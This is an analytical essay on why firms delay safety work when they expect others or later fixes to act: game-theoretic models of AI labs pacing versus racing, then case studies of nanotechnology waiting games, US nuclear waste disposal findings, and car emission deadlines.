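In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh work out, if a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never stops racing, the value of the leader's future falls from 10.3 to 10.2 years of profits. That small loss is enough to keep the leader racing. Both firms can keep pacing if each expects the other to respond to any breach by racing forever.

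In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger encourages restraint, the opposite of Tan's result. The results differ because a firm in their model can slow down, see whether its rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't, while Tan's model allows only one deployment. Companies that release a new model every few months are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, but they would be more like Tan's if one of them came close to a lead that nobody could reverse.

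Restraint also depends on how far safety has fallen behind. In a version of the model where the risk is a constant 3% a year above the threshold, two equally capable firms would pause if safety could catch up within about 3.7 years. If it needed longer, they would keep racing, because they would lose too much by pausing. A long delay in safety work could therefore remove the firms' reason to pause.

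Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only after a fixed lag. A firm can then race unseen and build a lead before its rival responds. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. Between the two cutoffs, pacing can hold only if the lag is short enough, and above the upper cutoff it can hold however long the lag is.

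At the same constant risk of 3%, that limit is about 18 years, so a few months of secrecy would hardly matter. At 1.8%, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is about one year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models, which would do the most good where the case for pacing is weakest.

### Who pays for faster safety progress?

In this model, faster safety progress favors restraint, because keeping pace with safety means giving up little growth when safety advances quickly. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the risk above the threshold is constant, the two cutoffs fall to 0.7% and 1.3%. A hazard of 1.5%, which would have made racing inevitable at g = 0.5, now makes permanent racing unsustainable.

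This is evidence against the idea that optimism about alignment holds back safety. Firms that expect rapid progress may find it easier to stay within safe limits. But the threshold in the model advances by itself. No firm decides whether to fund that progress, so the model cannot show whether a promise would reduce the funding.

Adding that decision brings back the problem of paying for what others can use. Suppose both firms are pacing and a research effort could raise g from 0.5 to 0.6. Each firm's future would then be worth 12.5 years of profits instead of 12. If the research cost nine months of one firm's profits, neither firm would pay for it alone to gain six months, even though the two would gain a year between them. If it cost less than six months of profits, either firm would gain by paying for it alone but would prefer that the other paid, so they would be back in the volunteer's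 dilemma.

Tan's model has the same gap because safety improves over time at a rate no player chooses, though Tan names safety spending as an extension. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) comes closer to the funding decision by assuming that safety knowledge must be built with the same computing power that advances capability. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

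Tsoy models an AI provider and the travel agencies that buy its chatbot, and lets each company choose its safety spending. The agencies free-ride on the provider. Suppose each agency wants 100 units of safety training in total. If the provider supplies 30, the agency adds 70, and if the provider supplies 60, the agency adds only 40. The total is 100 either way, so the chatbot is no safer when the provider supplies more. It becomes safer only once the provider supplies more than 100, when the agencies spend nothing.

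So overall safety need not fall when one party cuts its safety spending because it expects another to act. A promise would do harm in this setting only if the agencies cut back in expectation of training that the provider never delivers. That cannot happen in Tsoy's model, because the agencies decide after seeing what the provider has done.

The provider spends more when it has more bargaining power or more customers, because it recovers more of the benefit. It also spends more if it charges a flat subscription, because a fee for each unit of text discourages use. In some cases the agencies would jointly pay the provider for extra training, but each negotiates its own fee, so the provider never receives that money.

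This affects where a regulator should step in. A minimum safety standard for the provider that is below the agencies' own target changes who pays but not how safe the chatbots are. A minimum standard for the finished chatbot that is above that target makes the chatbots safer, provided the companies stay in the market. Similarly, while the agencies still pay for some of the training themselves, a small subsidy to the provider mostly saves the agencies money, whereas a subsidy to the agencies makes the chatbots safer.

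## Nanotechnology: broad promises, few investors and little safety data

A similar deadlock arose in nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices with structures smaller than about 100 nanometers, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. The description of this deadlock as a waiting game built on earlier work about promises that attracted people instead.

In the early 1990s, Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, studied how engineers decide what to work on. He concluded that they start from a promise more often than from a problem, contrary to the standard account. Scholars call this process the promise-requirement cycle. It begins when somebody promises that a new technology will do something useful. Once funders and other engineers accept the promise, they turn it into specifications, and money goes to people who try to meet them. Their work makes the field look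 more real, which supports the next promise.

One field van Lente studied was membrane technology, which filters liquids and gases. Engineers in the field kept asking what Shell was planning and how far companies in California had got, because they feared being left behind. Each company's efforts persuaded the others to take the field seriously. One interviewee even counted van Lente's study as evidence that the field had promise, since somebody at a university was writing its history.

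The cycle needs a promise that engineers can turn into specifications. Joly points out in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that people have to believe a promise before they see results, and that the most general promises are never really tested. Joly quotes a US commerce official who said in 2004 that nanotechnology might feed the hungry, enable the blind to see and replace failing organs, and that it would be unethical to halt it. No company could work out from hopes like these what to make, but they probably helped to win budgets. Annual spending under the US National Nanotechnology Initiative rose from roughly $500 million in 2001 to nearly $2 billion in 2010, according to *Trial and Error*.

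Parandian, Rip and te Kulve (2012), in *Dual dynamics of promises, and waiting games around emerging nanotechnologies*, describe the result as a paradox. Open-ended promises are powerful in policy debates but can hinder their own fulfillment, because companies hesitate to invest in a specific product while nobody has spelled out what buyers will want. Part of that hesitation is ordinary option value, since a company that waits can decide whether to invest once it knows more.

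Te Kulve used the term "waiting games" in *Emerging Technologies and Waiting Games*, which is about food packaging, where companies were slow to take up nanotechnology even though people expected great benefits from it. Robinson, Le Masson and Weil (2012) later introduced a journal issue on the subject in *Waiting Games*. They chose the term because the impasse goes beyond any one company's strategy and can persist even when everyone accepts that a technology is promising and that innovation is necessary.

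### Printed electronics

Most electronics start with a silicon wafer. In organic and large-area electronics, manufacturers would instead print circuits onto plastic foil with carbon-based materials, ideally in long rolls, as a newspaper press does. The promised products included bendable displays, lighting panels, cheap solar cells and radio tags printed on packaging. Market researchers tried to outdo each other's forecasts, and IDTechEx expected printed electronics to be worth $48.2 billion by 2017. The EU funded a good deal of research in the field between 2002 and 2006.

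Heidelberg, which makes printing presses, didn't want to build one for printing electronics before it had customers. Its manager for functional printing said the company wanted to avoid speculative development "until the technology and the market are more mature". Companies that might have assembled the products were waiting for better materials, but the chemical companies that could supply those materials didn't know which products to design them for. Nobody knew who most of the end users would be, and a director at Merck, one of the suppliers, said in 2007 that the market wasn't taking off because the technology was so uncertain and end users showed little interest.

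The clearest case of waiting is encapsulation, which means sealing a device against oxygen and moisture. Both ruin organic materials, so an organic solar cell doesn't last without a good seal. People in the industry knew this was the bottleneck but did only limited work on it. A better seal would be profitable only if the industry grew, but the industry could not grow much without one. It was also unclear how long the seal had to last, since a food package needs protection for weeks and a roof panel for decades.

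Companies had reasons besides vague promises to hold back, and Heidelberg may have been right to wait. Chemical companies were used to selling in bulk, and printing uses much less material than older methods, so even a success would have disrupted the way they made money. Silicon also kept improving, so printed circuits had to improve faster to catch up.

In late 2009, the researchers tried to help. They invited people from companies, research institutes and government to workshops in Eindhoven and Heidelberg, and prepared them with three invented histories of the next few years. Each began with somebody trying to break the deadlock:

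- The European Commission pays for a joint program on lighting. The panels perform too poorly and cost too much for general use, so the program switches to solar cells, but the participants learn how much depends on encapsulation.
- The British government orders electronic passports with printed displays and radio tags. Companies finally have a definite customer, until the program collapses over security. Germany does better by paying for shared work on encapsulation.
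- The chemical company DuPont calls a meeting of companies along the supply chain. They form alliances and make progress in manufacturing, then run into quality problems with real customers.

Most participants recognized the waiting game as their own situation, and many said afterwards that they understood the other companies' positions better. But the organizers had found it difficult to recruit potential end users, so the people whose requirements everybody was waiting for were largely absent.

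Parandian interviewed people in the field again in 2012 and found that little had changed overall. Governments were supporting regional clusters of companies in Germany, Britain, Finland and the Netherlands, but hardly anyone had tried an initiative as large as those in the scenarios. This is weak evidence about whether the remedies would work, because two workshops were very unlikely to change an industry.

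The Holst Centre in the Netherlands, 3M, Corning and several smaller companies had since announced better encapsulation methods, although reliability tests were still under way. This bottleneck had started to ease before anyone had settled what end users wanted, which suggests that the deadlock was less complete than the diagnosis implied. The evidence for the diagnosis is also mostly what people in the industry said about their own motives, some of it in workshops where the organizers had already presented the idea to them.

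Parandian and colleagues found a similar pattern in nano-enabled drug delivery, which would use tiny carriers to take drugs straight to diseased tissue. Senior managers from companies such as GlaxoSmithKline and Schering signed the vision paper for a European nanomedicine platform, but no large pharmaceutical company joined the platform's working group on drug delivery. Uncertain regulation may have contributed. *A game with rules in the making* describes how doubts about risks and oversight add to investors' uncertainty about nanomedicine.

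The science was also weak. One popular idea was that nanoparticles would collect in tumors because tumors have leaky blood vessels. Trial and Error describes funders treating this idea as a route to futuristic cancer cures years before there was solid evidence from humans. Drug companies that didn't invest may have been waiting for someone else to do it first, or they may have doubted that the idea would work.

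### Why chipmakers did not get stuck

*Why aren't they locked in waiting games?*, from the same research community, is about the semiconductor industry, which kept advancing. Each new generation of chips requires the makers of wafers, chemicals and lithography machines all to be ready at about the same time.

From the early 1990s, these companies shared a roadmap. One version, reproduced in *International Technology Roadmaps*, sets targets at three-year intervals from 1992 to 2007. The smallest features on a chip were to shrink from 0.5 to 0.10 micrometers, memory chips were to hold four times as much at each step, and the cost of processing a square centimeter of wafer was to fall from $4.00 to $3.50. A company that made lithography machines could start early on equipment for the 0.25-micrometer chips due in 1998 and expect its suppliers and customers to prepare for the same date. The companies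 that might have worked on encapsulation had no comparable targets.

The companies could set a target without knowing how to reach it. The 1999 edition of their roadmap used red boxes to mark problems with no known solution. Burggraaf (2000), in *1999 ITRS*, described a "red-box" wall for conventional chips beyond the 100-nanometer generation. The industry by then expected that generation in 2005, two years earlier than in the older roadmap. According to Gargini, who directed technology strategy at Intel, the roadmap's contributors had identified the main limits of the existing transistor in the mid-1990s. By 2011, chipmakers had put all the main remedies into production, including new insulating materials and fin-shaped transistors.

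The dates alone don't explain the chipmakers' success. Printed electronics also had roadmaps, coordinated by an industry association, but they did not end the waiting. Chipmakers already had a huge market for smaller and cheaper chips, and Intel was big enough to get its suppliers moving, while printed electronics had no company with that much influence.

The chip roadmap set dates and tests that the industry could fail, but it wasn't a full requirement either, because no named company had to meet a target or pay a penalty for missing one. The dates and tests were probably enough because each company expected to make money by being ready on time.

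### Two voluntary schemes for safety data

Nanoparticles of a familiar substance can behave differently from the same substance in bulk, which makes them useful but may also make some of them harmful. Few companies expect to make money from testing for toxicity. In the 2000s, regulators in Britain and the United States did not know enough about these risks to write rules, so they asked companies to volunteer the information.

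The British environment department, Defra (2009), reported after a consultation that drew 37 replies that there was so little evidence about engineered nanomaterials that it was difficult to judge how far existing controls covered them or what else might be necessary. Its voluntary reporting scheme opened in September 2006 and was to run for two years. Through the scheme, Defra asked companies and academic researchers for the physical and toxicological properties of the materials they worked with, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*.

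Starting with a voluntary scheme was defensible. In Science Media Centre's *scientists respond to DEFRA’s nanotechnology voluntary reporting scheme*, Gabriel Aeppli of University College London welcomed the scheme's voluntary, flexible format because paperwork should not deter innovation. The Royal Society also broadly supported the scheme, provided it did not delay research into health and environmental effects.

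The scheme received nine submissions in its first year, seven from industry and two from universities. By then, an advisory committee had called for better guidance to increase participation and make the data more useful (Bergeson, 2007, *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*). The count was still nine the following May (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). Defra's progress report then recommended that the scheme's objectives and data requirements be "more clearly articulated" (Technology Law Source, 2008). After twenty months, companies apparently still weren't sure what Defra wanted. The final total was eleven, and CSEP Library's *Voluntary Reporting Schemes and Nanotechnology* (2009) found no final review as of January 2009.

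The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held its first public meeting about a voluntary program in June 2005 and launched the program in January 2008 with the notice EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008). In the basic part of the program, companies would have six months to send in whatever they already knew about their materials, including hazards, exposure, uses and precautions. In the in-depth part, they would pay for new tests under a plan agreed with EPA. The agency contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations to encourage them to take part.

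EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) states that 29 companies or associations had sent information on 123 materials by December 2008. Most described the material, its uses and how they handled it, but very few supplied studies of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment. Only four companies had joined the in-depth part of the program, and EPA concluded that most companies "are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". After comparing the submissions with two outside databases, the agency estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market.

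EPA still considered the program a success, because it had learned a lot about which materials companies were making and how they managed the risks. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. The Environmental Defense Fund was right that the program didn't show whether the materials were safe, because a regulator would need the missing hazard data to assess the risk.

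### Were the companies waiting for rules?

It is well documented that regulators were waiting for data. Companies may in turn have been waiting for rules, but this is mostly an inference from how few of them replied, and it fits one part of the US program better than the other.

The basic part asked for information that companies already had. They could provide it without knowing the next year's rules, so option value explains little of their silence. When the British scheme opened, edie's *Defra seeks to clear up tiny problem* offered a simpler explanation, that companies might not want to share research they had spent a lot of money on. Companies also risked nothing by keeping quiet, while disclosing a hazard might have brought regulation on them.

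A company that pays for a new toxicity study before the regulator has chosen a method may have to pay for another one later. It may also hope that somebody else will do the study. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was organizing safety tests of 14 representative nanomaterials, and EPA had taken on the environmental testing of five of them, including carbon nanotubes and silver nanoparticles. A small nanotube company could reasonably expect to get some of the answers free. This is the volunteer's dilemma with outside help on the way, but the promise of help was specific rather than vague, with named sponsors and a list of materials.

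The four companies that agreed to new tests worked with carbon nanotubes or a carbon nanoparticle. US law treats a chemical as new if its molecular identity is not on EPA's inventory, and a company must notify the agency before making a new chemical commercially. Nanoscale silver therefore counts as ordinary silver, but carbon nanotubes count as new, which EPA clarified in October 2008 after some manufacturers had been confused. The agency could restrict the use of new chemicals, demand protective equipment or require tests, and it had reviewed more than 50 notices for new nanoscale materials since 2005. So the volunteers came largely from a part of the industry where EPA could already require tests. With only four companies, this could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if companies are more willing to volunteer when they face a credible threat of being forced to test.

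Compulsory reporting for the other materials came slowly. When EPA published its interim report, Canada was already preparing a mandatory survey, while EPA said only that it would consider using its legal powers to require reporting and testing. A US reporting rule for nanoscale materials took effect only in 2017, nine years after the voluntary program began, and it required existing information, not new tests.

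Parandian and colleagues remark that some people may be happy with a waiting game, since civil society groups had called for a moratorium on products such as nanoparticles until their safety was clear. That argument works when companies delay the product, as they did in printed electronics. In nanomaterials, companies held back the tests but sold the products anyway. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, the EPA had identified more than 1,000 nanomaterials that were probably already in commercial production.

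## Nuclear waste: US reactors licensed on the expectation of later disposal

American nuclear plants have run for decades without anywhere to dispose of their waste. Between 1984 and 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, relied on a formal finding that a permanent repository would be available in time.

A nuclear fuel rod works efficiently in a reactor for four to six years. When operators take it out, the spent rod gives off enough radiation to kill someone next to it within minutes, and it stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Spent rods cool in pools of water at the plant, and operators can later move them to large concrete and steel casks. Experts agree that the rods should end up deep underground, according to *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 2012 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The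 United States still has no repository for them.

### How the date moved and then disappeared

In 1977, an environmental group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop licensing reactors until it had established that there was a safe way to dispose of their waste. The NRC refused, but stated as a matter of policy that it "would not continue to license reactors" without reasonable confidence that safe disposal would come in due course (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2010). The NRC itself would judge whether it had that confidence.

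Two years later, the appeals court ruled on a challenge to bigger fuel pools at two plants, Vermont Yankee and Prairie Island, whose licenses were due to expire in 2007 and 2009. The court left the permission for the pools in force but told the NRC to consider whether there would be somewhere else to put the fuel by those dates and, if not, whether it could safely stay at the plants.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) answered in 1984 with five findings, which appear in its *NRC Waste Confidence Positions*. It had "reasonable assurance" that deep disposal was technically feasible and that at least one repository would be available by 2007–09, when the two plants' licenses would run out. Much of its confidence came from the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which set up a disposal program with milestones and funding. Public interest groups objected that the Act was too ambiguous to support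 such a forecast. The NRC conceded that its decision was "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction" and committed to reviewing it at least every five years.

Under a rule that accompanied the findings, the environmental review for a reactor license did not have to discuss what would happen to the fuel after the license expired, so opponents could not fight a reactor on that ground.

| Version | When the NRC expected a repository | How long fuel could safely stay in storage after a reactor's license ended |
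|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–09 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years, counted from the end of any renewed license |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1990) explained the first change by arguing that naming a year for something decades away would imply more precision than anyone had. It also lengthened its review cycle from five years to ten. Seven of the 11 commenters were power companies or their trade association, and most commenters supported the new version. The commission left that version unchanged in 1999 and later refused to amend it when petitioned by Nevada, where the proposed repository site, Yucca Mountain, is located (*State of Nevada; Denial of a Petition for Rulemaking*, 2005).

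By 2008, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was expecting a wave of applications for new reactors and wanted to settle the waste question for all of them at once. It asked the public whether the finding should still contain a date. The NRC's *Consideration of Environmental Impacts of Temporary Storage of Spent Fuel* (2010) summarizes the answers. Environmental groups, several states and Nye County, where Yucca Mountain stands, wanted a date, partly to push the federal government to meet its responsibilities. The State of Nevada unusually sided with the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute in wanting none. They generally thought that a date would be speculative and that storage would be safe however long it lasted. Nevada probably also objected because a date put pressure on it to accept the repository, and the industry because a missed date could put reactor licenses at risk.

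The NRC dropped its expected date for a repository, saying it could not predict how long the politics of choosing a site would take. It still thought a repository could open within 25 to 35 years of a federal decision to build one. If that is right, a decision in 2027 would mean a repository opening between 2052 and 2062.

### New York v. NRC and the rule that followed

Four states, an Indian community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 version in court and won. The court decided the case under the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1969 law that makes federal agencies study the environmental consequences of major actions. The NRC argued that its finding did not license anything. The court held that the finding was itself a major action because the NRC would rely on it in every licensing decision, where nobody could contest it.

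An agency can avoid a full study if it shows that there will be no significant impact. To show this, it must consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, unless the likelihood is practically zero. "Reasonable assurance" of a repository does not mean that the chance of ending up without one is practically zero. The NRC therefore had to examine what would happen if no repository was ever built, and it had not done so. The judges remarked that it apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

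The court also found two gaps in the NRC's case for storing fuel at the plants for 60 years. The NRC had inferred that future leaks would be harmless because past leaks had been. It had also estimated the likelihood of a fuel-pool fire without examining what such a fire would do. But the court did not find that storage was unsafe or say that the country needed a repository before the NRC could license another reactor.

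Two months after the ruling, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing final licenses that depended on the finding, but kept reviewing applications. The halt ended in October 2014, when the NRC's new rule, *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014), took effect. The Limerick plant got a 20-year extension the same week (Dillon, *NRC Rule for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel Takes Effect*, 2014).

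The new rule is based on a study of three cases: a repository opens within 60 years after a reactor's licensed life ends, within 160 years, or never. The NRC considers the first the most likely. For fuel kept at the plants, it rated almost every impact as small in all three cases, including accidents and effects on public health. The main exceptions were possible damage to historic sites and, if no repository ever opens, the rubble from rebuilding the storage facilities. For the case with no repository, the NRC assumed that somebody would replace the casks about once a century and that regulators would supervise them indefinitely.

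The D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the rule. Because the states had won their earlier case, the NRC had to analyze the possibility that the repository would never be built. Once it had done so, it could keep licensing reactors without predicting when a repository would open.

### Who was waiting for whom

The NRC only predicted a repository, while the Department of Energy was responsible for providing one and had a specific duty to utilities. Under the 1982 Act, utilities signed contracts to pay the department a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity for disposal (Cawley 2009, congressional testimony). In return, the department was required to start collecting their spent fuel by 31 January 1998, but it failed to do so.

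The Department of Energy had nowhere to take the spent fuel because it needed a site and money from Congress. One repository would be enough for the whole country, but each state would prefer that another host it, a situation close to a volunteer's dilemma. In 1987, Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada. The state, which has no nuclear power plants, did not think hosting the repository was worthwhile.

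Nevada formally objected in 2002, and Congress overruled it within about three months. The department applied for a license in 2008. Opponents and other participants raised 318 objections, and the NRC's licensing boards accepted all but 17 for hearing. In July 2009, Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid of Nevada announced that the Obama administration had agreed to end the licensing effort, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). The department moved to withdraw its application in March 2010. South Carolina and Washington, which had their own waste awaiting disposal, sued to keep the project alive.

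Congress never changed the law to match that decision. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that Yucca Mountain is still the only authorized candidate site, though it has no funding. In January 2026, the department invited states to volunteer to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could include storage or disposal sites for spent fuel.

Meanwhile, commercial reactors have produced about 97,000 metric tons of spent fuel, according to the Department of Energy's 2027 budget request, *Nuclear Waste Disposal*. Most of it is still at reactor sites, a quarter of which no longer have a working reactor. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) expects another 40,000 tons before the existing reactors' current licenses expire.

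By September 2025, utilities had paid $21.8 billion in fees and interest on late fees, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. Investment income has helped raise the fund to $51.4 billion. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fund took in about $2 billion, and the department spent $22 million on the program. Utilities stopped paying the regular fee in 2014, after the appeals court ordered the department to propose cutting it to zero. They still owe $2.8 billion, largely for fuel used before April 1983, because their contracts let them defer that payment until the department collected the fuel.

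Utilities also sued the department for breach of contract and won. The government had paid them more than $10 billion in damages by 2024. The Heritage Foundation's *America Can’t Duck and Cover From Washington’s Nuclear Waste Disposal Failure* cites an audit that put the liability at $44.5 billion. The damages are a weak incentive for the department to meet its deadline, because they are paid from a general government fund for court judgments and not from the department's own budget.

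### California's ban and Finland's timetable

California refused to rely on the promise of later disposal. In 1976, it barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste. Pacific Gas & Electric challenged the law, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in 1983. Only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but the justices accepted that California was acting for economic reasons, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste might become very expensive to run or have to close.

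Nobody has started building a commercial reactor in California since the law passed, so the state has avoided whatever waste new plants would have made. That may not be much, because American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s. The law did nothing about fuel from plants already running or under construction, such as Diablo Canyon. It also didn't bring a repository any closer, because the companies it held back had no power to open one, and the federal officials who did lost nothing when a reactor in California wasn't built.

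Finland's government set a timetable in 1983 for the companies that produced the waste to choose a site by the end of 2000 and be ready to start disposal in about 2020. They chose Olkiluoto, an island that already had reactors. The local municipality, which had a legal veto, agreed in 2000. Construction began about four years later, going by eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026).

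The Finnish government granted the operating license on 22 October 2026, the world's first for a spent fuel repository. The regulator's safety review, which the government originally wanted by the end of 2023, took until August 2026. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva, the company that built the repository, still has to complete tests and pass an inspection, and has not said when operations will start. Finland is therefore at least six years behind its 1983 timetable. The repository will hold 6,500 tons, about a fifteenth of what American reactors have already produced.

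Finland's dates alone don't explain the difference, since the American program had an earlier one. Finland also left responsibility for disposal with the companies that made the waste, two of which own Posiva, and the repository was built where the local community had agreed to it. A comparison of only two countries can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

### Did the promise cause the delay?

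The promise of later disposal can be the cause only if somebody believed it and did less as a result. The Department of Energy is unlikely to have done so, since it has spent $7.5 billion on Yucca Mountain and other work toward a first repository, and applied for a license. According to C3 News Magazine, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later concluded that the site was dropped for political reasons, not technical or safety ones. That doesn't prove the site was suitable, because the licensing boards never ruled on the 301 objections they had accepted.

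Congress is a better candidate. Had the NRC refused to license reactors in 1984, the owners of unfinished plants would have had a strong reason to press Congress for a repository. The Heritage Foundation's *Obama Administration* argues that the link between waste and licensing hardly mattered for 30 years, because no utility wanted to build new plants. But about 30 reactors ordered earlier received their operating licenses after the 1984 finding, so utilities had a lot of money at stake.

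Under that pressure, Congress might have forced a repository on some state sooner, or it might simply have changed the law so that licensing could continue. When the court struck down the finding in 2012, the NRC took 26 months to produce a new environmental study, and the search for a site made no progress.

Opposition from Nevada and its allies in national politics probably explains most of the delay. The confidence finding better explains why reactors could keep producing waste throughout it.

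### What waiting has cost

The delay may not have done much harm. Dry casks have no moving parts, and the NRC's study found little environmental damage even if the fuel stays in them for another 160 years. Waiting could also help if somebody finds a better use for the spent fuel, because it is easier to retrieve from a cask than from sealed rock. The Trump administration is investing in recycling spent fuel, according to the American Action Forum's *Can U.S. Nuclear Waste Management Keep Up With the Nuclear Renaissance?*.

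This defense depends on the cask, which keeps the danger roughly constant at a known cost while there is no permanent solution. An AI company that postpones alignment would need a similar safeguard, such as a reliable way to contain its models, and that safeguard would have to keep working as the models became more capable.

Even for nuclear waste, the defense is stronger on safety than on fairness. Electricity customers paid for disposal they did not get, and taxpayers are now paying the damages. Towns where the reactor has closed still store its spent fuel after losing the jobs it provided.

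## Cars in the United States: dated emission limits and two decades of argument over airbags

American utilities could keep running reactors while the date for a waste repository slipped, because somebody else had to build it. Around 1970, the US government gave carmakers two sets of deadlines that they had to meet themselves, one for cleaner exhaust and the other for protecting people in crashes even if they didn't wear a seat belt. The companies fought both. They began fitting catalytic converters, which break down pollutants in the exhaust, on 1975 models, but they did not have to fit airbags until the late 1990s.

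Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, describe catalytic converters and airbags as close to an ideal natural experiment, because the industry and the years were the same. One important difference is that a catalytic converter works whether or not the driver cares about smog, while seat belts, the cheap alternative to airbags, work only if people wear them.

### A limit that carmakers could not yet meet

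Earlier federal law allowed exhaust limits only as strict as existing technology could meet, so a company that developed a better device risked facing a stricter limit. In 1967, the cabinet secretary responsible for the limits testified that there had been "a long period of waiting" for better technology. Two years later, the Department of Justice sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired with one another to delay emission controls.

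At the end of 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by at least 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. Laws that set a standard existing technology cannot meet are called technology-forcing. Lawmakers knew that the necessary technology did not exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from MECA, the trade association for emission-control manufacturers. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

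The table shows the limits in grams per mile, including two that the government added later.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit for 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1970 law, for 1975 and 1976 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim limit for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9 | 2.0 |
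| In force by 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

A company could ask EPA for one extra year to meet the 1975 limits if it had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. EPA refused five such requests in May 1972. Carmakers and their suppliers had by then tested about 500 cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had run for the 50,000 miles that the controls had to last.

EPA filled the gap with a calculation. It multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for aging. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, the factor was 0.80, so a car that emitted 0.50 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would pass with a predicted 0.40. EPA thus expected the cars to get cleaner with age, assuming that owners would replace the catalyst once. General Motors (GM) had not tested the type of catalyst that EPA preferred, so the agency estimated how GM cars without a catalyst would perform with one.

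### The extra year

Ford, GM, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester took EPA to court. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (February 1973), Judge Leventhal sent the decision back to the agency because its calculation rested on doubtful assumptions. He also reasoned that refusing a necessary one-year delay could cause serious economic harm, while granting an unnecessary one would do little environmental damage, since 1974 models already emitted much less than uncontrolled cars.

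A deadline that everyone expects to be relaxed can reward the company that does least to meet it. EPA had the power to stop sales of every car that failed the emission limits, but about one in seven American jobs depended on car production, and Leventhal did not believe the agency would ever use that power. If one of the big companies failed in 1974, EPA would more likely relax the limits for everyone. That would hurt whichever company had prepared best, apparently Ford. Stronger controls made cars harder to drive and could reduce fuel economy by up to 12%, so Ford would have been selling cleaner but less attractive cars than its rivals.

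EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus granted the extra year in April 1973 but attached conditions. His reasons appear in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). Ford and GM had told EPA they could introduce catalysts in California first. Ruckelshaus required every carmaker to do this by setting California limits that conventional cars could not meet without catalysts. Californians bought about a tenth of all new cars, so each company would learn to mass-produce catalysts without risking its whole output.

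A single intermediate limit for the whole country would have worked less well. Companies with weaker technology might have needed catalysts on nearly all their cars, while the leaders used few or none. EPA was confident that GM could meet the original limits with at least 93% of its sales, compared with 55% for Ford and zero for Chrysler. The court had worried about Ford's lead two months earlier, but Ford no longer seemed to be ahead.

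Ruckelshaus granted the delay mainly because of the difficulty of manufacturing enough catalysts. Equipping every conventional car would have required about ten million in the first year, from companies that had never mass-produced them. Carmakers had an interest in exaggerating this problem, but two suppliers, Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, shared the concern. Ruckelshaus took them seriously because a delay would cost them sales.

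Competition also made it harder to claim that nothing could be done. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, which made Mazdas, planned to sell large numbers of cars with new kinds of engine that could achieve even lower emissions without a catalyst. Six cars in GM's latest test group had completed 50,000 miles, and three of them met the limits. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that a 1975 car with a catalyst would cost about $160 more than one with the 1973 controls, including $57 for the catalyst.

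The government's antitrust case had ended in an agreement that barred carmakers from sharing research on emissions. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, argues that this left an information vacuum. Unlike chipmakers, who could plan around a shared roadmap, carmakers could not pool what they knew, so EPA had to use its hearings to find out what was feasible.

### Five or six years late

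Catalysts arrived on 1975 models, along with the unleaded gasoline they needed, because lead ruins them. But the final limits kept being delayed. By 1975, their start date had slipped to 1978, and carmakers were asking to freeze the existing limits for five years starting in 1977. Their arguments, listed in the Congressional Record, included the risk of unemployment and the need for more time to develop alternatives to the conventional engine.

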